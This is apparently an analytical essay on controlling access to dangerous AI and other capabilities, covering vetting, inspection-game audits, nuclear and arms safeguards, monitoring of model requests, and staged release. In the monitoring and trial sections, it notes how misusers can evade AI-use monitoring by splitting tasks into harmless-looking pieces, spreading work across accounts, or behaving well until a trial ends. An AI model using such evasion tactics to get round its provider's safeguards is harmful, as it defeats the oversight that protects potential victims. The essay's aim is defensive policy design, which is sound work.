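The United States has a much longer record of vetting people who handle dangerous biological material. The Federal Select Agent Program, which began in 2003, regulates laboratories that work with materials such as anthrax bacteria and the poison ricin. An organisation must register its facilities, its planned work and everyone who will have access. Government inspectors visit before approving it, and the FBI checks each person against electronic records.

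At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 registered organisations were approved for access, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's annual report for that year. The programme granted 4,210 approvals during the year, including renewals, and the FBI identified 18 people whom the law bars from access, a refusal rate of about 0.4%. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had convictions for crimes punishable by more than a year in prison, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and one had been the subject of a ruling on their mental condition by a court or similar authority. Four people appealed, and all lost.

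The low refusal rate has three possible explanations. Few people with bad intentions may want this work. Those who know they are ineligible may not bother to apply, which is plausible because the grounds for refusal are public. The U.S. Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, which inspected the FBI's part of the process, concluded that it provides a clear standard for access. The check may also miss most of the people it should stop. Every ground on which the FBI refused people in 2024 is a matter of record, and someone with a clean record who plans an attack would pass.

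Since 2003, the programme has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers, and no reported illness or death among the public, from work in regulated laboratories. This is reassuring about the system as a whole, including its inspections and safety rules, but it doesn't show how much vetting contributes. If only one applicant in 100,000 would ever misuse a pathogen, the record might look just as good without vetting.

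Thorough vetting can also be very slow. Two of the 15 organisations with applications under review in 2024 had applied in 2019. The programme approved one in 2024, and the other gave up. A five-year delay is hardly different from a refusal for a laboratory that needs to study an outbreak.

The best-known case of suspected misuse by an insider predates the programme. In 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and politicians in the United States, killing five people and sickening 17 others. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick. Ivins held a security clearance and had worked on anthrax vaccines there for about two decades. He died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case.

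Part of the FBI's evidence was that the spores in the letters shared several rare mutations with spores in a flask that Ivins controlled. In 2011, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed this work and found the link weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The similarities were consistent with the flask being the source, but the council said the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone.

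If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, almost any vetting procedure would have approved him, because he had a relevant job, a long record of useful research and a government clearance. The FBI's records check began in 2003, and he kept working at the laboratory for several years after that. The check now expires after three years, so it has to be repeated. But someone who changes after passing could still work for up to three years before the next check, which would search the same databases and find nothing if the change had left no record.

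### Do identity checks favour large institutions?

An overall pass rate can hide large differences between groups. Suppose nine in ten honest applicants work for established companies and the rest are independent researchers. If 99% of the first group pass but only 60% of the second, the overall rate is still about 95%. Even a very skilled freelancer who looks for software flaws in her spare time may have no company registration, security department or lawyers to read the terms, all of which a bank has.

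Daybreak is some evidence for this objection, since individuals cannot normally apply for Red. The early participants OpenAI named included US Bank and the security company Zscaler.

OpenAI's main reply is that clear rules are fairer than personal judgement. In April, it said it wanted objective criteria, such as identity verification, and increasingly automated decisions so that it would not arbitrarily choose who gets access. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* quotes OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin as saying that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers". At the time, Anthropic was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organisations. Objective rules make favouritism harder, but an objective rule that admits only businesses to the top tier still excludes every independent researcher.

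In September, the company also committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support, with priority for defenders on small budgets, such as water utilities, community banks and volunteers who maintain open-source software. This helps organisations that qualify but could not otherwise afford to take part, though not applicants who lack the documents to qualify.

A third route is to give access through intermediaries. OpenAI lets approved security companies build its cyber models into their products and services, so a small utility can benefit without having direct access to the most permissive model. This is probably the right arrangement for organisations with no security specialists. It is less useful to an independent researcher, who needs to direct the work herself and may want to examine those companies' products.

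There is a reasonable case for treating institutions differently from independent researchers, because institutions usually have a longer track record and more to lose. In the standing example, admitting any group is worthwhile only if at least 500 honest members get in for every misuser. If a holder cannot reach that ratio for independent researchers, it does better to exclude them, even though nearly all of them are honest. But approving a company does not vet its staff. Under Daybreak, a company's own administrators choose which employees get access. The Select Agent Program checks every individual, about 39 per organisation on average, and an AI company could require individual checks for its top tier.

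Holders could also accept evidence that doesn't depend on having an employer. If a researcher has spent several years reporting dozens of serious flaws to software makers, and waited for each to be fixed before publishing it, an impostor would need a lot of time and money to fake that record. Giving weight to such records would let in more honest independent researchers while making it only slightly easier for misusers to get access.

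## Auditing recipients after they get access

Auditing can catch people whom vetting misses, including recipients who start to misuse a capability only after getting access. The prospect of an audit can also deter misuse, and much of the theory concerns how few audits a holder needs to deter it.

### The inspection game

In the inspection game, one party decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to look. Suppose that a recipient gains g from misuse if nobody inspects, and pays a penalty F if the holder does. When the holder inspects with probability p, misuse earns the recipient (1 − p)g − pF on average. It stops paying once

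p > g / (g + F)

With g = 1 and F = 4, the holder has to inspect more than 20% of the time. Raising the penalty F to 9 would lower that threshold to 10%.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same condition for states bound by an arms control treaty, except that p is the chance of detecting a violation. Holders should define p that way too. If an audit finds misuse only half the time, the holder needs to audit 40% of the time to have a 20% chance of detecting it.

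False accusations further raise the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, because a recipient who may be penalized anyway has less to lose by cheating. If the holder wrongly accuses an honest recipient 10% of the time, and the recipient loses 2 units each time, the required chance of detection rises from 20% to 24%.

A penalty of 4 units would not deter a misuser who expects to gain 50 unless the chance of detection exceeded about 93%. An audit can at most stop such a person early, and only if the holder can end access. In the standing example, a misuser who faces a 20% chance of a perfect audit at the end of each month on average keeps access for about 4.5 months instead of ten and does about 223 units of harm instead of 500.

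### Why some misuse survives

The 20% rule assumes the holder will inspect that often. But once every recipient behaves, each audit costs money and finds nothing, so a holder that is free to change its mind will audit less. Recipients who foresee this have a reason to start misusing the capability again.

The game settles where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. Let c be the cost of an inspection and L the loss it prevents when there is misuse. The holder would stop inspecting if misuse were rarer than c/L and would inspect everyone if it were more common, so misuse continues at a rate of exactly c/L.

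Suppose a programme has 200 recipients, all of them opportunists with g = 1 and F = 4. An inspection costs 0.05 units and prevents a loss of 50, so c/L is 0.1%. Each month the holder inspects 40 recipients, which costs 2 units, and the misuse it misses causes a loss of another 8. The total of 10 units is half of the programme's monthly benefit of 20.

The rate of misuse, c/L, does not depend on the penalty, F. Doubling F would let the holder inspect less often, but it would not change the rate of misuse.

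If a holder instead committed to inspecting 21% of recipients every month, it would spend about 2.1 units and face no misuse from these recipients, because they would no longer gain from it. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non-constant-sum game*, analysed an early model in which the inspector can announce a random strategy in advance. Avenhaus extends the idea to inspections that sometimes raise false alarms. The inspector announces how sensitive its test will be, choosing the lowest false-alarm rate at which cheating is no longer attractive, and the other party complies. A holder could make such an announcement believable by paying outside auditors in advance for a fixed number of inspections, or by letting a public lottery choose whom they visit.

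Committing to enforcement in advance has a drawback. Leshem and Tabbach's *Commitment versus flexibility in enforcement games* considers harm that enforcement can still put right. An enforcer that waits can match its effort to the amount of misconduct it sees, but one that has committed in advance can't. A holder can get some of the benefits of both commitment and flexibility by committing to a minimum rate of random audits and keeping some staff free to follow up alarms.

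Ticket inspection on public transport is a familiar example of the game. In Avenhaus's model, the share of passengers who travel without paying equals the cost of checking one passenger divided by the fine, so the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, Munich's city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because habitual fare-dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone.

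### Spreading a limited number of audits

Auditors can usually make only a limited number of inspections, and a recipient can keep track of how many remain. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a game in which an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods, and the other party sees each inspection. If a holder can audit a recipient twice in ten months, and the penalty is four times the gain from misuse, von Stengel's formula gives a 13% chance of an audit in the first month. A recipient planning a single act of misuse worth 1 unit can expect a net gain of about 0.36 units. Even if the holder commits to its random schedule, the recipient behaves only while some inspections remain, because after the second audit it can misuse the capability without risk of being caught by an audit.

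Drawing lots afresh every month avoids the problem. A 20% chance each month also averages two audits in ten months, but a recipient who has just had two in a row faces the same risk next month as everyone else. This works on a fixed budget, since with 200 recipients the holder can do exactly 40 audits every month, as long as it picks the names at random from the full list, including those already audited.

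### Deciding whom to check before granting access

Economists have also studied how to ration checks before an allocation. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, consider a principal with one good to give away. Each applicant knows how much the principal would benefit from choosing them, and the principal can learn this only by paying for a check. Applicants pay nothing. The best mechanism works as follows:

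1. The principal picks a favoured applicant and a threshold.
2. Applicants report their values, and the principal subtracts from each the cost of checking it.
3. If nobody other than the favoured applicant is above the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the good without a check.
4. Otherwise, the principal checks whoever has the highest net value and hands over the good if the report was true. A liar gets nothing.

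No applicant gains by lying, because the favoured applicant's report matters only if another applicant passes the threshold, and in that case nobody can win without a check.

Suppose there are two applicants, their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each check reduces the principal's payoff by 0.08. The principal should give the good to the favoured applicant unless the other claims a value above 0.4. The average payoff is about 0.61, compared with 0.59 for always checking the higher claim and 0.50 for choosing blindly.

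Applicants are better candidates for default access if they are hard to check, if the expected value of giving them access is high, or if that value is fairly certain. A national cyber defence agency might meet all three conditions, since much of its work is secret and few of its staff are likely to misuse the capability. That would support giving it access by default and checking other applicants instead.

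But in the basic model, giving the good to any recipient is better than keeping it. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that their results extend to a principal who would sometimes rather keep the good, and a holder of a dangerous capability is usually in that position. In the running example, admitting an unchecked applicant loses 4.01 units on average, so refusal is the sensible default, and a perfect check is worthwhile if it uses less than 0.99 units.

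Real applicants also arrive one at a time, and a holder may run out of checks before it runs out of places. *Optimal Sequential Assignment with Capacity Constrained Verification* (2026) covers this case. Depending on how many places and checks are left, the holder can either admit the next applicant unchecked and save the check for later, or check only applicants whose claims exceed a cut-off and turn the rest away.

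### Checking afterwards, with limited penalties

In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017), the principal first gives the good away, later learns the recipient's true value, and can then destroy only a fraction k of what a liar gained. Because a liar keeps the rest, the weakest applicant must have at least 1 − k times the strongest applicant's chance of winning. Otherwise, weak applicants would do better to lie.

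With many applicants, the best procedure is a kind of lottery:

1. The principal asks each applicant whether their value is above a threshold.
2. Everyone who answers yes goes on a shortlist, along with a random selection of those who answer no.
3. The principal draws the winner from the shortlist, or from all applicants if the list is empty.
4. If the winner falsely answered yes, the principal imposes the penalty.

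With few applicants, the principal instead lets them claim any value within a limited range and picks the applicant with the highest claim, breaking ties at random. The principal penalises the winner if they inflated their claim.

Limited penalties reduce the value the principal can expect. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the penalty takes three-quarters of the gain, the principal can get at most 0.67 on average, however many people apply. If the principal could instead check applicants perfectly and for free in advance, the average would come close to 1 with a large enough pool.

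In the standing example, where there is room for everyone, the same logic implies that the holder would admit every applicant who claims to be honest and a share 1 − k of those who admit to being misusers. The expected total is 990 − 5,000(1 − k), which is positive only if penalties remove more than about 80% of a misuser's gain. No holder would knowingly admit misusers, but a milder form of the idea is acceptable: offering a limited version to everybody gives people with weak credentials less reason to lie to get the full one.

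Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk point out that the timing of the check is not essential in itself. If the principal could always recover the entire good and checks were costly, their model would become equivalent to that of Ben-Porath and colleagues. This equivalence does not hold for dangerous capabilities, because revoking access does not undo the harm a misuser has already done. Penalties are also limited in practice, since a recipient can't pay more than it owns.

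### Random or scheduled audits

Surprise audits keep recipients from tidying up beforehand, but *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) finds that the best timing depends on what the inspector wants from the visit. In its model, the quality of a firm's product changes over time, partly through effort that nobody else sees, and an inspection reveals the current quality. An inspector that mainly wants to keep the firm working hard should inspect at a constant random rate, so that the chance of an inspection is the same every day. One that mainly wants information should use fixed dates, because an inspection soon after the last one would reveal little new.

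An inspector that wants both leaves each firm alone for a set period after inspecting it. When the period ends, it inspects some firms immediately and the others at random times.

Access programmes have another reason to prefer surprise audits. A recipient who uses the capability for attacks may be caught anyway through a victim's investigation. An audit several months away is then a weak threat, because the recipient may have lost access by that time, so the holder has to maintain a constant risk of an audit in the near future. Regular audits are a cheaper deterrent when misconduct postpones its own discovery, as when a laboratory diverts grant money and thereby delays the discovery that would end the grant. It also makes sense to space out unreliable audits, since a second audit a week after the first will probably miss the same evidence.

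In a model where the inspected party can report its own lapses, Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, find that inspecting on a regular schedule achieves the most compliance, with the inspector suspending the schedule while a reported lapse lasts. A holder could similarly give customers who report stolen passwords time to fix the leak before the next audit.

Most programmes can combine these approaches. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns outside reviews of AI developers, not their customers, suggests that periodic reviews could provide a baseline while reviews triggered by events respond to changes in risk. But the two sides may disagree about whether a triggering event has occurred. Unannounced visits avoid that dispute and are standard in nuclear safeguards, drug manufacturing and food hygiene.

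How far back auditors can look may matter as much as when they arrive. Suppose a holder audits every fifth month on a known date, and a misuser does 50 units of harm in each month of misuse. If the auditors can see only the current month, the misuser can stop every fifth month and do 400 units of harm over ten months without being caught. If the auditors can read five months of records, they catch the misuser at the first audit, after at most 250 units.

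### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material under the non-proliferation treaty, has unusually precise goals for its audits. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) defines a significant quantity as roughly the amount of material from which a state could make a nuclear explosive. The agency aims to detect the diversion of that much within a set time:

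| Material | Significant quantity | Time limit for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | The same | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the time limit for detecting diversion should roughly match the time a state would need to turn the diverted material into weapon components, assuming it had already built and tested everything else. Longer limits may be acceptable where the IAEA has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities. An AI company could likewise set its own limits by estimating how long a capable misuser would need to do serious damage with each model.

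These goals are of little use if inspectors can't get in. Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, shortly before Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in a 12-day campaign. Seventeen months later, Iran had still not let inspectors see the plant or return to any of the bombed facilities, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant* reports that the agency did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

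The larger worry is the uranium Iran had already enriched. Just before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg enriched to up to 60%, roughly ten significant quantities. The time limit for such material is one month. Associated Press' *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026) reports that a year after the attacks, the agency had no information on the stockpile and described itself as "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities".

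In the language of the inspection game, Iran has reduced the chance of inspection to zero, so penalties for what inspectors find cannot deter it. The penalty has to apply to refusing inspection. A holder can write this into its terms by treating a refused audit as a failed one. If the recipient uses the capability on the holder's own computers, the holder is also better placed than the IAEA to act on a refusal, because it can switch the capability off.

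Audits can also fail when inspectors have access to everything they are supposed to inspect. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme largely outside the facilities it had declared, while the IAEA kept verifying the declared material. Similarly, a customer in an access programme could do routine work on the approved account and misuse the capability through another account.

### End-use checks on exported arms

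The United States audits foreign buyers of its weapons. The State Department's Blue Lantern programme covers commercial sales, and the Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme covers sales between governments. Under Blue Lantern, embassy staff may contact or visit a buyer before the State Department grants an export licence, or after the goods have arrived. They record an unfavourable result if their findings don't match the licence. The reason may be that the buyer resold the goods without permission or would not cooperate, or that nobody could confirm the delivery.

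The State Department chooses Blue Lantern cases by risk, not at random, so the share of unfavourable results is a poor measure of how much exported equipment is diverted. Suppose buyers divert 20 of 1,000 shipments, and officials check 100 suspicious ones, including 15 of the 20. Then 15% of the checks would be unfavourable, although the true rate of diversion is 2%. A rising share could mean more diversion or better targeting. Choosing cases by risk finds more violations per check, but a holder that wants to know the overall rate of misuse must also audit a random sample.

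War makes such programmes harder to run. In January 2024, the Defense Department's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for more than $1 billion of the roughly $1.7 billion in especially sensitive equipment that the United States had sent to Ukraine. The evaluation did not try to establish whether anyone had diverted the equipment.

### Monitoring the use of AI models

An AI company that runs a model on its own computers can screen every request, but it may have trouble telling which ones are harmful. Suppose that 940 honest recipients and one misuser each send 1,000 requests a month, and that 100 of the misuser's are harmful. A program that flags half of the harmful requests and 0.1% of the others will flag about 990 requests. Only 50 of those, or about 5%, will be harmful.

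Counting alarms by account works much better. The misuser's account has about 50, while the average honest account has one, and almost no honest account would reach ten if false alarms occurred at random. But they don't, since a professional security tester may trigger dozens in an ordinary week. A misuser can also spread the work over 50 accounts so that each looks average.

Published cases suggest that the time to detection varies widely. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 described a group that had used the company's models to attack organisations in one country over nine months. In November 2025, the company described an espionage campaign aimed at about 30 organisations. It had detected the campaign in mid-September, then spent ten days mapping it and banning accounts as it found them. In the running example, nine months of misuse would do 450 units of harm, and each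 ten days that a misuser stays active after detection would add about 17 units.

Anthropic's own monitoring may also have missed the forum group that used Mythos Preview for two weeks, since the company's response to Bloomberg's story mentioned only a report of unauthorised access.

Companies can describe only the misuse they find, so the published cases probably make detection look faster than it is. A holder could get a better estimate by planting accounts that imitate misuse without telling its monitoring staff, much as it can test its vetting. If the staff caught 30 of 50 such accounts within a month, and that rate held each month, a real misuser of similar skill would go undetected for about 1.7 months on average.

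### Customers' privacy

Monitoring also exposes honest customers' work. A bank may send a model its source code, and a security firm may send details of flaws that its clients have not yet fixed. Stored copies of this material are also an attractive target for thieves. AI companies therefore offer some business customers zero data retention, meaning they do not store requests or answers once the model has replied.

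A company can still use automatic filters to block requests from these accounts as they arrive. But it can't review past requests, so it may miss a task that someone has split into harmless-looking pieces over several weeks. False alarms are also harder to resolve, because neither the reviewer nor the customer can check the original exchange unless the customer kept a copy.

Recording everyone is worthwhile only if it prevents enough misuse. In the standing example, with 940 honest recipients, one misuser and no audits, the expected total is about 440 units. Randomly auditing 20% of recipients each month would cut the misuser's expected harm by 277 units. But if each honest recipient loses 0.2 units in confidentiality from being recorded, and each audit subtracts another 0.05, the losses come to about 282 units. The total would therefore fall slightly, unless the audits also deterred misuse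 or caught recipients who began misusing the capability later.

But if only 200 recipients have the most dangerous version and the misuser is among them, recording and auditing just those 200 costs about 60 units and still saves 277. This is a good argument for letting ordinary customers keep zero retention while requiring records from anyone who wants the most permissive models.

Some customers with strong reasons for secrecy, such as hospitals and defence contractors, will need those models too. These customers could store the records themselves. Before deleting its own copy of an exchange, the AI company would compute and keep a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the text. In an audit, the customer would hand over the exchanges that the auditor selected, and the auditor would check them against the fingerprints. A missing record would have to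 count as a failed audit, or misusers would delete the incriminating ones. The company still couldn't search for patterns across several customers' accounts, so this arrangement is better suited to large organisations it has already vetted than to anonymous or new accounts.

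## Opening access in stages to learn about harm

Vetting and auditing work better when the holder of a capability knows how many people would misuse it, which it rarely does. Staged access is partly a way to find out, since the first group's behaviour can show whether it is safe to admit more people. Stages can also give defenders a head start by admitting them first, but the holder can learn from the first group whoever is in it.

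### When a trial beats full release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model such an experiment. A developer has an AI product that may harm people who don't use it, and nobody yet knows how badly. In the first of two periods, the developer chooses how many people can use it. Their use may produce a public signal about the harm, with probability

π(μ₁) = (μ₁/κ)^α

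Here μ₁ is the number of users and κ is the number at which a signal becomes certain. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so the first few users add the most information. In the second period, the developer releases the product to everyone or withdraws it. Some uncertainty remains even after a signal, because certain harms take longer to appear.

From society's point of view, a trial is better than full release when

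u − i < (N + χ)σ²

The left side is what one more user gains from the product, u, minus the harm they can expect to do to themselves, i. On the right, σ² is the harm that this user is expected to do to each of the N people in society, and χ is the developer's own exposure to that harm. If the left side is at least as large as the right, the developer should release the product to everyone immediately, since full release is worthwhile in itself and yields at least as much information as any trial. If the right side is larger, immediate release loses value on average, but the results of a small trial may be good enough to justify a later release.

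Opening access in stages works only if the developer can still withdraw the product. If it can't, a trial has no value in the model, and society should simply compare expected benefits with expected harm.

In the standing example, suppose about 940 honest applicants have passed the vetting. The holder thinks it 80% likely that one of the ten misusers also passed, and 20% likely that the vetting failed and all ten did. The ten months divide into two periods of five. In each period, full access produces 470 units of benefit and either 250 units of harm with one misuser or 2,500 with ten, for an expected value of 470 − 700 = −230. Suppose also that α is 0.5 and that a trial with half of the applicants is certain to reveal how many misusers passed.

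| First period | Value in first period | Chance of a signal | Expected value in second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Admit everyone | −230 | 100% | 176 | −54 |
| Trial with 470 people | −115 | 100% | 176 | 61 |
| Trial with 275 people | −67 | 77% | 135 | 67 |

The best trial has about 275 people. If the holder thought the chance that the vetting had failed was below about 10%, it should admit everyone at once.

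A developer deciding alone would usually run a larger trial than a regulator acting for society, or none at all. It bears only part of the harm, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is also more optimistic. For both reasons, it expects to lose less from the trial and to gain more if the results are good. In the example, a developer that collected all the benefit and bore 80% of the harm would test on 470 people. One that bore half of the harm would expect to gain 120 units in the first period and would skip the trial.

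### Why taxing the harm does not fix this

Economists' standard remedy for an externality is a Pigouvian tax, which charges whoever causes harm its full cost. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risks, because the developer then bears every cost that society does and chooses the same trial the regulator would.

A tax on harm fails when the developer is privately more optimistic than the regulator. Suppose the developer in the example must pay for all the harm but thinks the vetting is only 15% likely to have failed, not 20%. It would test on 470 people instead of 275. If it thought failure was 9% likely, it would admit everyone. Raising the tax would help only if the regulator knew how much to raise it, and a developer certain that its product is harmless would ignore any tax on harm.

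The regulator could instead charge the developer in advance for the harm the regulator expects. The developer would then face the right cost today, but it would still overestimate the chance of good news. With its 15% estimate, it would test on about 310 people. Correcting for this optimism would take a higher surcharge for more optimistic developers, which gives each developer a reason to feign pessimism. A single rate based on the average developer avoids that problem but is wrong for most individual trials.

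Guerreiro and colleagues propose two steps instead:

1. The regulator uses its own estimate of the risk to decide whether the product needs a trial and, if so, how many people may take part.
2. After the trial, it either approves full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product.

The regulator doesn't have to ask what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as the regulator, so each wants a trial at least as large as the limit and fills every place. The regulator also doesn't have to bind itself in advance, because at each step it does what it then thinks best.

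The comparison covers only taxes that charge the same amount for each user. A tax that confiscated all revenue from a trial of the wrong size would work equally well, but it would in effect be a limit on the trial's size. A more serious weakness is that the mechanism is optimal only according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer's optimism is correct, the regulator will make the trial too small and may block a good product.

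Financial regulators already use something similar. Since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced its "regulatory sandbox" in 2015, more than 50 regulators have let firms test products on a limited number of customers. Guerreiro and colleagues also see Project Glasswing as a trial of this kind. But Anthropic itself chose the group and the size of the trial.

### Moving the limit as evidence comes in

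The analysis so far assumes that everyone sees the trial's results. In practice, a developer may learn things about its technology that a regulator cannot see. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule with the best worst-case outcome when the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. Their rule charges a fixed fee for taking part, adds no charge for each step of development, and sets a hard limit on the number of steps.

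Steps below the limit carry no charge because, in this model, the developer always wants to go further than the regulator wants it to. If bad news persuades the developer to stop, the regulator would want it to stop too. A charge for each step could make the developer stop when the regulator would prefer that it continue.

The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which the developer is confident enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would stop. Suppose the developer and society each gain 1 unit per step if the technology is safe and lose 1 unit per step if it is harmful. If it is harmful, society also loses 0.1 units times the square of the number of steps. A developer that is 60% sure the technology is safe expects to gain 0.2 units from every step, so it never stops. Society's expected payoff after l steps is 0.2l − 0.04l², which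 peaks at 2.5 steps and falls to −12 by step 20.

In the worst case, each step that passes without disaster makes the developer just confident enough to take another. If nothing limits this process, the expected damage can grow without bound.

When the regulator is learning too, the best limit changes with the regulator's beliefs. In the example, a regulator that expected to learn nothing more would set the limit at 5 steps if it was 60% sure of safety and at 80 steps if it was 90% sure. (The first limit is above 2.5 because the fee passes the developer's expected gain to the regulator.) But the regulator should change the limit only in response to what it learns for itself. If developers could raise the limit by reporting good news, they would all report good news. A regulator without the expertise to learn anything would therefore have to keep the initial limit.

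A holder could treat its recipients the same way. It could charge them a flat fee to join, let them use the capability freely up to a cap, and raise the cap only on the basis of its own audits.

### Learning by waiting or by use

How fast access should widen depends on where the evidence of harm comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, argue for going slowly. In their model, a new technology can spread to every sector of the economy, but it may prove disastrous, and a sector that has adopted it may be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes a future one less likely. People learn about this risk at the same rate however many sectors use the technology, so early adopters take a risk without adding any information.

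Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and a sector using the technology then has a 50% chance of getting stuck with it. By Bayes' rule, the 20% falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year.

Surprisingly, adoption should take almost 60 years if the technology improves by 3.8% a year. A more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and a short delay loses little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. But in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, adoption should speed up as the technology improves faster. The slow timetable depends on figures that are only illustrative.

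Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people often discover harms only by using a technology. In his model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses it. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology also does 5 units of damage, and the chance of harm is 30%. Full use then loses 0.5 units on average in the first period. But it also reveals whether the technology is harmful, which waiting would not, so society can stop if it is harmful and continue if it is safe. With second-period gains discounted by 10%, continuing adds 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 units on average, so immediate adoption has an average net gain of 0.13.

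If society can't reverse adoption, the effect of being able to learn about harm depends on its initial beliefs. An optimistic planner should adopt more slowly than it would if there were nothing to learn, while a pessimistic planner that would otherwise refuse the technology may want to try a little of it.

Gans calls the alternative to learning by use "lab learning", and considers it more reliable for drugs and physical products than for technologies that change how people behave. A holder of a dangerous capability needs both kinds of learning, because it can hire experts to find out what an AI model can do before anyone else gets access, but it can't find out in a laboratory how many applicants would misuse it.

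When adoption is reversible, the best policy in Gans's model is full adoption or none, while in Guerreiro and colleagues' model it is a small trial. The difference comes mainly from how information grows with use. In Gans's model, doubling the number of users doubles the chance of discovering harm, so a small trial has no special advantage. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, most of the information comes from the first few users. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in AI development. The case for such experiments is strongest when a few users are enough to expose a problem.

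OpenAI's release of the language model GPT-2 in 2019 is an early example of staging in AI. The company worried that people would use the model to mass-produce misleading text, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones over the following months and the largest in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave OpenAI and outside researchers time to study the risks. But anyone could download each version, so OpenAI could not have withdrawn one after releasing it. Each stage also introduced a larger model instead of giving more people access to the same one, and little misuse of a weak model is limited evidence that a stronger one will be safe.

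### What a clean trial proves

Suppose n recipients take part in a trial and none misuses the capability. If the true share of misusers were r, the chance of seeing no misuse would be (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. The holder can therefore be 95% confident that the share is below 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

In the running example, about 0.1% of recipients are misusers after vetting. A trial with 100 people and no misuse shows only that misusers make up less than 3% of recipients, which would still allow 28 misusers in the full programme. The programme does more good than harm if that share is below about 0.2%, and establishing this would take 1,500 recipients with no misuse. Lowering the bound to the true rate would take about 2,800, roughly three times as many recipients as the holder has.

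A small trial can still change the holder's decision if the holder has other evidence. In the earlier example, the holder thinks there is a 20% chance that the vetting failed and let in all ten misusers. A trial with 100 people chosen at random has an 89% chance of exposing no misusers if there is one in the pool, and a 33% chance if there are ten. If the trial exposes none, the holder should lower its estimate to about 8%, which is just low enough to justify admitting everyone. If it exposes a misuser, the estimate should rise to about 61%.

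These figures assume that the holder notices all misuse. If it has a 50% chance of catching each misuser in the trial, the rule of three becomes a rule of six, and a clean result lowers the 20% estimate only to about 13%. The holder should then keep most applicants out for now. To learn how much to trust a clean result, it could plant fake misusers in the trial and see how many it catches.

The holder should also count people rather than requests. If 100 recipients send a million harmless requests, the holder learns a lot about the model's ordinary behaviour but learns about the intentions of only 100 people.

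The trial group must also resemble the people who get access later. Holders tend to start with partners they know, but a clean record among 50 large companies is poor evidence of how thousands of freelancers will behave. A holder could reserve some places in the trial for approved applicants drawn at random. This would make the trial riskier, but it would give better evidence about whether wider access is safe.

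### Misusers who wait

Even a large random trial can underestimate harm if misusers behave well until it ends. They may want to avoid detection, as the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview did, and the prospect of wider access after the trial gives them another reason to be careful.

Hua and Watson (2022), in *Starting Small in Project Choice*, study this problem as a game between a manager and a worker. In each period, the manager chooses the stakes, and the worker either cooperates or betrays the manager. Cooperation benefits both in proportion to the stakes. Betrayal gives the worker a one-off gain, causes the manager a loss and ends the relationship. Some workers gain so much from betrayal that they will betray the manager sooner or later. The manager can't tell which workers these are, and wants them to betray while the stakes are low.

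If the stakes rise quickly, these workers wait before betraying. Suppose that at full stakes a worker earns 1 unit a month by cooperating or 20 units by betraying, and values next month's gains 10% less than this month's. At stakes of s, betraying now brings 20s. Waiting a month brings s now plus a later betrayal worth 0.9 × 20s′ today, where s′ is next month's stakes. Waiting is better if the stakes rise by more than about 5.6% a month.

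So if a manager raises the stakes by 5% a month, this worker defects at the start. But at that rate, going from 1% of full stakes to 100% takes almost eight years. If the manager instead doubles the stakes every month, the worker cooperates until the stakes reach their maximum.

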